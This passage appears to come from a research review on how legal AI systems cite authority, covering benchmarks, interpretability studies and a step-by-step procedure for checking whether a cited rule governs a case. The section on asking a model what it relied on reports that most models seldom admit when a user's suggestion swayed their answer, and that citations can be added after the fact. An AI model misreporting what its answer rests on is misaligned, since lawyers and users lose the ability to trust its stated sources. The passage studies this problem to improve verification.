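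Models prompted to name the authority they relied on named the right one in 67% to 100% of answers. Their verdicts changed much less often, in 30% to 77% of the human rights and Supreme Court cases and 43% to 50% of the contract cases. Some of those changes were probably noise, because rewording human rights questions without changing their meaning altered 14% to 23% of verdicts.

An unchanged verdict can be correct, since a state may have violated both articles or neither. A fairer comparison uses only cases in which the right answers differ. Models changed their verdicts in 50% to 67% of the 12 contract cases of this kind.

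That still doesn't prove that the models ignored the obligation in the question. Their accuracy on the full set of contract cases was between 58% and 77%. If a model considered each obligation separately and made independent errors at those rates, its verdict would change in about 51% to 64% of the cases where it should. Ordinary mistakes could therefore produce almost the same result. The study gives good reason not to assume that a verdict depends on the authority a model names, but it doesn't establish how often the two are independent.

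Sadhu and colleagues also replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" in excerpts from US court opinions and asked models to choose the missing holding. The models changed their choice in at most 21.7% of cases. Demir also found that models can usually identify the holding from the surrounding passage, so a small effect may mean the model relied on the legal context instead of a familiar name.

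### Asking the model what it relied on

A user could ask the model whether it needed a source, but most models answer this badly. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven leading models factual questions, each with an answer suggested by the user. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in those four repeats.

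Nine of the models acknowledged a suggestion that had influenced their answer in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases, but it also credited the user in 65% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, these rates were 55% and 23%, respectively.

Training can make a model better at reporting what influenced its answers. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own answers, adding a final line to each that correctly stated whether the answer had depended on a suggestion the model was given. Its accuracy, averaged over suggestions that did and did not influence the answer, rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where 0.50 is chance. When they instead trained it to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, accuracy in the final answer stayed at 0.50. The first method also helped with retrieved passages, but the researchers tested short factual questions, not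 legal questions with several interacting rules.

### Looking inside the model

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers gave the model simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", with either a document containing the answer or an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to add a citation.

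The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal values at the point where it produced the answer were not among those that most affected this decision. The researchers conclude that the model can choose a citation in parallel with answering, rather than basing the citation on the answer. A legal AI system that worked this way might respond to a question about appeals by citing a document about veterans' benefits because both name the Department of Veterans Affairs, even if the document has no information about appeals.

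This method can explain what triggers a citation and sometimes correct citation errors. Strengthening the relevant parts of the model restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. But most of the evidence comes from one small model and one-sentence documents. On questions that required several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

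Tracing an answer to training text is even harder. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured how including or leaving out a training example changed a model's predictions. Examples with a strong influence usually shared wording with the text being predicted, but the paper suggests that more capable models might be influenced by texts that have a similar meaning and no shared wording. The models and training sets were much smaller than today's.

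An answer that states a common legal rule may have no single source. If thousands of documents state the 30-day deadline, removing any one of them would probably not change the answer. A search of open training data can show that the rule appears often, but not which copy produced a given answer. Even a perfect trace to a particular web page or internal feature would not show whether the other party was a federal agency, so it would not settle whether the deadline applied.

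### Does the origin matter if the citation is right?

Lawyers often reach a conclusion from experience and then look for authority. A judge cares whether the authority supports the argument, not when the lawyer found it. By the same reasoning, a person who receives the right deadline with the right rule has no complaint if the model added the rule afterwards. Citations added afterwards aren't necessarily less accurate either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* summarises a 2025 comparison in which human reviewers found hallucination rates of 41% for citations written with the answer and 37% for citations added afterwards.

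This is a good argument about a single answer that someone has checked. The rule supports "60 days" whether or not the model relied on the rule to produce it. If the model recalled the deadline independently, its agreement with the rule may be slight extra evidence that the answer is right.

But a lawyer who expects 30 days may later search, find the exception for federal agencies, and correct the advice. A system gets the same benefit only if it can revise its answer after the search. If it only looks for a passage with matching words, it will tend to find support for whatever it has already written.

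Where an answer came from also affects how much its agreement with another source counts as evidence. Suppose a client's note to a lawyer gives the deadline as 60 days, and a model that has read the note gives the same number. If the model would have given 60 days without the note, its answer provides some independent confirmation. If it took the number from the note, the lawyer still has only one source, even if the model cites the rule.

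Some settings restrict which sources a system may use. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) describes a system that must use only knowledge acceptable under the norms of civil litigation. Its designers therefore want to check whether information came from the retrieved documents or from the model's training. A true statement from training could still break the procedural limits, and citing a document that matches the statement would hide where it came from.

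Where the answer came from matters most when the law changes. Suppose Congress shortened the 60-day period to 45 days and a law firm updated its database the same day. A model that takes the deadline from the retrieved rule would start giving 45 days, but one that answers from memory could still give 60 while citing the updated rule. The firm would have had no warning, because that model's answers were correct before the change.

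## How to check whether a cited authority governs the case

A law firm can check whether a 60-day answer is right by comparing it with the cited rule and the facts of the case, without knowing how the model produced it. Programs already do parts of this comparison well. But most tests of these programs cover whether a source exists and supports the answer, and few cover whether it governs the case.

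### When an authority warrants a claim

Taranukhin and Shwartz define warrant as a relation between a claim, an authority and a legal context. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the procedural stage and the kind of user. An authority warrants a claim if it exists, applies in that context, is current on that date, has the status the answer gives it, and supports the claim. So the same sentence with the same citation can be warranted for one person but not for another.

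The test covers only consequential claims, which are those that could change what the user does. "You have 30 days to appeal" is consequential, while "deadlines vary" usually isn't. Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways an answer can fail. The examples here apply them to appeal deadlines:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Existence | Citing an appeals decision that no court issued |
| Attribution | Citing Rule 26, on how to count days, for the length of the appeal period |
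| Authority status | Presenting the Justice Department's guidance as binding on courts |
| Jurisdiction | Giving New York's state deadline for a federal case |
| Temporality | Giving the three-month period from the 1940 Code |
| Procedural posture | Counting from the judgment while a timely request for a new trial is pending |
| False-premise compliance | Explaining why veterans get only 30 days, because the user assumed that they do |
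| Epistemic overreach | Stating a firm deadline when the user hasn't said who the other party was |

For each consequential claim, a reviewer also records how the cited source relates to it, using one of seven labels:

- **Direct support:** the source states the claim and the case meets its conditions, as when Rule 4(a)(1)(B) supports "60 days" against a federal agency.
- **Inferential support:** the claim follows from the source through a legal step, such as a definition or a cross-reference.
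- **Partial support:** the source supports only a narrower claim.
- **Contradiction:** the source refutes the claim.
- **No address:** the source discusses the topic but doesn't settle the point, like an agency web page that describes appeals without giving the deadline.
- **Out of scope:** the source doesn't apply because of place, date, status or procedural stage, like a California trial order in a housing dispute in British Columbia.
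- **Unsettled:** valid sources conflict, or none of them resolves the question.

These labels don't fit near-miss authorities well. "Out of scope" doesn't explicitly cover rules for a different kind of party, so Taranukhin and Shwartz label the 30-day rule in the veterans' case as partial support, though two careful reviewers could easily disagree about that label.

Reviewers separately judge whether the system responded appropriately. The appropriate response may be to answer, narrow the answer, ask for a missing fact, warn, correct a false premise or abstain. An answer that states an unsupported deadline as settled law scores zero on this part.

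Taranukhin and Shwartz also weight errors by the harm they could do:

weighted error = weight of unwarranted claims ÷ weight of all consequential claims

Suppose an answer makes three claims, one of them about a deadline, and reviewers give the deadline a weight of 5 and the other two claims a weight of 1 each. If only the deadline is wrong, the weighted error is 5/7, or 71%, while the unweighted error is 1/3, or 33%. These weights are invented, and nobody has yet compared such weights with the harm users suffer.

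#### A pilot without a model

To try out the labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six prompts and three answers to each. In each set, one answer cites a familiar rule or states a default, one refuses or gives a general disclaimer, and one says only what the law supports. They divided the 18 answers into 42 pairs of a claim and an authority, and labelled every pair.

All 18 answers passed the check for real sources on the right topic, because the researchers wrote them that way. But five of the six default answers made a claim that the law did not support. The exception was the answer to the twin of the veterans' question, in which the opponent is a private company and the 30-day rule governs. The six refusals made no false legal claims but failed because a more useful answer was available.

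The pilot tests the labels, not any model, so it doesn't show how often systems make these mistakes. It is also an easy test of the labels, because the same people designed them, wrote the answers and did the labelling. The researchers propose that independent annotators next label real outputs from several systems. They accept that their case would be weaker if the labels rarely changed which systems looked reliable.

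A first full benchmark with 250 prompts would take an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert work, or 30 to 60 minutes per prompt. This is slower than automatic scoring but practical for a narrow subject such as federal deadlines.

### What two legal benchmarks score

Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, introduced LegalHalBench, a set of 1,988 Chinese legal questions. The civil questions come mainly from people who consulted a law firm, and the criminal ones from court judgments. The benchmark gives three scores:

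- the share of cited statutes whose name, number and text all match the reference
- the relevance of the cited statutes to the question, from 0 to 10
- the truthfulness of the legal claims, from 0 to 10.

The researchers' own specially trained model did best on the first score, with 38.4%, ahead of GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model.

*CitaLaw* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses 500 questions from the public and 500 from China's legal qualification exam. Its system finds a relevant law article, attaches it to the most similar sentence in the answer, and has a language model judge whether the article implies that sentence. For exam questions, it also attaches court cases and compares their circumstances, illegal acts and outcomes with the answer.

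| What a reviewer needs to know | LegalHalBench | CitaLaw | Warrant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the source real? | Checks name, number and text | Takes sources from a collection | Checks every source |
| Is it on the topic? | Scores relevance | Searches for similar text | Necessary but not enough |
| Does it support the claim? | Scores truthfulness | Scores each cited sentence | Uses seven labels |
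| Does it fit the place and date? | Only if the data set fixes them | Only if the data set fixes them | Records both |
| Is it binding? | Hardly covered | Separates statutes from cases | Records legal force |
| Should the system have asked a question? | No separate score | No separate score | Scored |

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that both benchmarks could accept the near-miss citation in the veterans' case. The 30-day rule is highly relevant to a question about appeal deadlines, and it implies the sentence "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil appeals", even if the answer then gives the user the wrong advice.

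This may be slightly unfair to LegalHalBench. Hu and colleagues compare each cited statute with the most similar one in the reference. If the reference contains only the provisions that govern the question, subparagraph (A) would fail because its number is wrong. The score would then count the near miss as an error, but would not distinguish it from an invented statute.

CitaLaw's scores also can't show where an answer came from. Llama3-8B scored 67.4 out of 100 for citations on questions from the public, even though it answered from memory and the system attached the sources afterward. It scored 86.7 when it had the retrieved documents.

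### Finding bad citations in a brief

Liu and colleagues built a test called LePhantomCite to see whether AI can find citation errors made by others. Of its 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 come from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers inserted errors into half of these excerpts. The other 300 are summaries of court holdings that language models wrote for the study by Dahl and colleagues, and Liu's team checked them by hand.

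The five types of error are a case that doesn't exist, a case name paired with another case's reference, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a misstatement of what the court decided. Altered and unaltered cases had similar citation counts, so a program couldn't find the errors by accepting famous cases and flagging obscure ones.

The results use precision, recall and F1. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, 10 of them wrong, and a program flags 20, including 8 of the wrong ones. Its recall is 8/10, or 80%, and its precision is 8/20, or 40%. F1 combines the two:

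F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In this example, F1 is 0.64 ÷ 1.2, or about 53%. A program that flagged all 100 citations would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, giving an F1 of about 18%.

In the plain setting, a model read the excerpt and listed the errors. In the agentic setting, it could also search a free case database and the web and open court opinions, with a limit of 30 steps before answering. All figures are percentages.

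| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 25.3 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, agentic | 16.9 | 66.9 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5, plain | 36.9 | 58.2 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5, agentic | 40.8 | 84.4 | 55.0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, agentic | 76.1 | 62.8 | 68.8 |

Claude Code has the highest F1, but a lawyer might still prefer GPT-5, which missed about 16% of the errors, compared with 37% for Claude Code. A missed error can lead to sanctions, while a false alarm takes a few minutes to check. Searching doesn't always improve F1. Gemini found more errors with search but raised so many false alarms that its F1 fell.

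False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error, far more than in a careful lawyer's brief. In the example with 100 citations, the program wrongly flagged 12 of the 90 good ones. If only 10 of 1,000 citations were wrong and the program's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would catch 8 bad citations and wrongly flag 132 good ones, for a precision of about 6%.

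With search, GPT-5 found every invented case and every mismatched name, 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated holdings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Claude Code found under 4% of the wrong page numbers. This weakness is partly due to free databases, which often lack official page numbers. GPT-5 also ran out of steps on many excerpts, which accounted for 37% of the missed errors analysed.

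The five error types don't include citing a real, accurately described case that doesn't govern the dispute. A brief that correctly stated the 30-day rule in the veterans' case would pass every check.

### When the reference list is incomplete

A program that checks whether a source exists has to compare it with some list, and a real source may be missing from that list. The free database lacked 132 genuine citations in the test portion of LePhantomCite. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged 11%. Claude Code often avoided the mistake by looking for the opinion's content elsewhere.

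Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, shows how much this can distort a reported hallucination rate. Four models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law. Ovcharov checked the statute articles they cited against a citation graph, which records the articles Ukrainian courts have cited, and counted any article missing from the graph as hallucinated.

When checked against a graph of about 467,000 citation records, 15% to 21% of the models' citations appeared to be hallucinated. Ten weeks later, Ovcharov checked the same answers against a rebuilt graph with 331 million records. The rate fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%, and the ranking of the models changed.

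The smaller graph penalised rare law. If courts have cited an article k times and the graph keeps a random fraction p of all citations, then

probability that the article is in the graph = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The smaller graph had about 0.14% as many records as the larger one. If each citation has a 0.14% chance of being kept, an article with 1,000 citations has about a 75% chance of appearing in the smaller graph, while one with 100 citations has about a 13% chance. When Ovcharov simulated this random loss, the results came within 0.018 of the smaller graph's actual scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

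An incomplete checking tool can therefore itself favour common authorities. A model that cited the right but rarely used provision would look worse than one that cited a familiar provision in every answer. Training a model to do well on such a check would reward it for citing common authorities.

Ovcharov also looked up flagged articles in a separate register of legislation. The smaller graph had flagged 54 articles in a fifth system's answers, and all of them were real. The larger graph flagged only four articles across all the models. Two were invented, including Article 393 of a housing code that ends at Article 193. Another was real, but no court in the graph had cited it, and the fourth may have been repealed.

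With the larger graph, the check is good at spotting invented article numbers but can no longer distinguish the models. Almost all their citations exist, so the differences between models are small, and 100 questions are too few to detect them.

### Whether the cited case supports the claim

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether models can check a short claim against the full text of a court opinion. They used the explanations that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as "(holding that the contract was void)". They generated 3,396 claims from 85 decisions of New York's highest court. Each claim is one that the opinion supports, contradicts or doesn't mention.

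Of the seven models, Gemini 3 Flash did best and was right 97% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B did worst and was right 81% of the time. Gemini may have had an advantage, because the researchers had also used it to collect the examples they based the claims on.

Models noticed contradictions more reliably than missing support. On average, they accepted 4.3% of contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of claims that the opinion didn't mention. Llama accepted 48.8% of these unmentioned claims. The hardest claims mentioned a relevant precedent that the opinion never cites, and models labelled these correctly only 72% of the time. The hardest contradicted claims swapped the majority's view with a dissent's.

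General legal knowledge sometimes led models to accept claims that the court's opinion didn't support. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion identifies the offense only by the section of New York's traffic law that the defendant violated. Most models accepted the claim based on what that section covers.

Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the words aren't in the opinion. A lawyer who looked up the section might call it inferential support, and the description is accurate. But a checker that fills gaps from memory will also approve a familiar rule that the cited case never stated. In the veterans' case, it could accept a decision about something else as authority for the 30-day deadline because the deadline is well known.

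Using several models should help, since only 8 of the 3,396 claims fooled all seven. Demir found a similar benefit from requiring two models to agree on a holding.

### Whether the cited document is still in force

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested language models that judge another system's answers. The test used RFCs, the numbered technical standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force. The publisher's index records which RFC replaced which, so the researchers had a reliable answer key.

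For example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821, an earlier standard for sending email, in 2008. An answer that cites RFC 2821 for a later date is wrong. The researchers compared such errors with three kinds of correct answer:

- one that cites the new document
- one that cites the old document for a date before the replacement
- one that cites an older document that a newer one updated but did not replace.

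The last two identify judges that reject any old document. In an early trial, Qwen 2.5 32B rejected 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also rejected 43 of 48 correct citations to old documents that were still current on the date in question.

The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no statement that one had replaced the other. When they also had a complete record of replacements, the four judges in the main experiment caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, about as many as a simple lookup would catch. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed those old documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught.

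| Judge | Documents only | With incomplete record | With record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, made little difference. The warning helped three judges catch most of the cases the incomplete record had made them miss, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly labeled 8 of 48 updated documents as replaced when the record came with the warning, and none when it didn't.

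Shah and colleagues note that trusting an official-looking record can be reasonable. But the gap may go unnoticed, because the judges usually passed the outdated citation without comment. A gap in a reference list can make real law look invented if a provision is missing, or old law look current if its replacement is missing.

This is some of the most direct evidence about technical standards, but it addresses only whether a standard has been replaced. The judges didn't have to decide whether a standard covered the product or system in question, which was the difficulty with the level crossing.

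### A checking procedure

These steps for checking a citation start with the quickest. The example is the person who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs in a judgment entered on 1 May 2026. A chatbot told them, "Yes, you have 30 days under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A)."

1. **Resolve the reference.** Find the exact provision in an official source. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) exists, so the citation passes. If a search had found nothing, the next step would be to try another source, since the first might be incomplete.
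2. **Fix the place and date.** The judgment comes from a federal district court, so the federal rules apply and New York's state rules don't. The right text is the version in force on 1 May 2026, which includes amendments up to December 2025.
3. **Test each condition against the facts.** Subparagraph (A) requires a civil case, and this is one. But it also begins with exceptions for subparagraph (B), for certain requests made after judgment, and for prisoners' appeals. The citation can't pass until someone has ruled out all three.
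4. **Look for a rule that displaces it.** Subparagraph (B) applies if a United States agency is a party, and the Department is one. It therefore displaces the 30-day rule. The checker should also ask whether anyone has requested a new trial, because that could change when the period starts.
5. **Read the passage for support.** Subparagraph (B) gives any party 60 days from the entry of judgment. It supports "60 days" but wouldn't support counting from the day the person received the judgment in the post. Counting starts on 2 May, so the last day is 30 June 2026.
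6. **Change one governing fact and ask again.** Replace the Department with a private company and leave everything else alone. The chatbot should now answer 30 days and cite subparagraph (A). That period would end on Sunday 31 May, so Rule 26 moves the last day to Monday 1 June.

The original answer fails at the fourth step. If the chatbot had cited subparagraph (B) and given 60 days, the first five steps would have been enough to confirm the answer. The sixth step tests the chatbot rather than the answer, so it matters most to someone who plans to rely on the chatbot again. If the chatbot also gives 60 days for the private company, its correct answer to the veterans' question is no evidence that the answer depended on who the parties were.

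The procedure also shows when to ask the user for more information. A user who says only "I lost a federal civil case" hasn't given the fact needed for the fourth step. Until the user knows who counts as a party, filing by 1 June is safe because it meets both deadlines.

#### What machines can do and what needs a lawyer

Machines are best at the step of resolving references. GPT-5 scored perfectly on invented cases and mismatched names, which suggests that a person need only review what the program flags, provided the database is fairly complete. Date-filtered search also scored highly in French tax law, so software can find the text in force on a given date, though a lawyer may have to decide which date applies.

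Some of a provision's conditions are factual and easy for a program to check, such as whether the Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency. Others call for legal judgment, such as whether an employee's act was connected to federal duties. Models tend to accept a provision when only some of its conditions fit, so a program should list every condition with the fact that meets it, and leave a blank where the user gave no fact.

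Checking whether another rule displaces the cited one is the hardest step to automate. A program can follow cross-references and retrieve neighbouring provisions, but a search that finds no exception doesn't prove that none exists. The exception may be in a different statute or a recent decision, or depend on a maxim that courts apply inconsistently. A lawyer who practises in the field is more likely to know where to look.

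Models can partly check whether an opinion supports a claim. Given the full opinion, the best models judge short claims very well, so they are useful for a first pass. A lawyer should still read the passage behind any claim that could lose the case if it is wrong, and decide whether the source is binding. Programs can also generate and run many altered versions of a question, but someone who knows the law has to decide which fact to change and what the new answer should be.

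### Measuring commonness and applicability together

Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend pairing each test question with a near-miss version that changes the place, date, party, procedural stage or another fact. A test could combine these pairs with counts from an open training text, like the counts Mozafari and colleagues made.

The tester would choose many pairs of related rules, one common and one rare, and count both in the training text of an open model such as OLMo. Each pair would need one question that the common rule governs and another, differing in a single fact, that the rare rule governs. The tester would ask each question many times and fit a formula to the citations:

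log odds of citing the rare rule = c × log(rare count ÷ common count) + d × v

Here v is +1 when the rare rule governs and −1 when the common rule governs. The number c measures the effect of commonness, and d measures the effect of the case's facts. If models cite rules only because they apply, c will be near 0 and d will be large. If they cite rules only because they are common, d will be near 0.

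Both effects can be present in one model. The table shows the results for invented values of c = 0.5 and d = 1.5, using natural logarithms:

| Rare rule's count compared with the common rule's | Correct when the common rule governs | Correct when the rare rule governs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 82% | 82% |
| One tenth | 93% | 59% |
| One hundredth | 98% | 31% |

This model uses the facts equally in every row, but it gets most questions about the rarest rules wrong. The over-citation ratio for each row would show how much it overuses the common rule.

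A positive c would not show why commonness matters. The tester could check whether the model hadn't learned the rare rules by repeating every question with the text of both rules supplied. If c falls to about 0, missing knowledge was probably the cause. If c stays high, the model favours the common rule even when given the text of the rare one.

The test would also need controls for recency and similar wording. The tester should count each pair as one observation, however many times the model answers. With 24 pairs, as in the study of internet standards, at least six must change in the same direction, and none in the other, for a standard statistical test to find a significant difference.

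It is hard to count how often a legal provision appears in the training text. The same provision may appear as "FRAP 4(a)(1)(B)", "Rule 4" or "the 60-day rule", or the text may state the deadline without naming any rule. Internet standards would be easier to start with, because each RFC has a unique number and the publisher's index records what replaced it and when. A tester could ask a model which RFC applied on a date before a replacement and on a date after it. The test could include some pairs in which the old RFC is more common in the training text and others in which the new one is.
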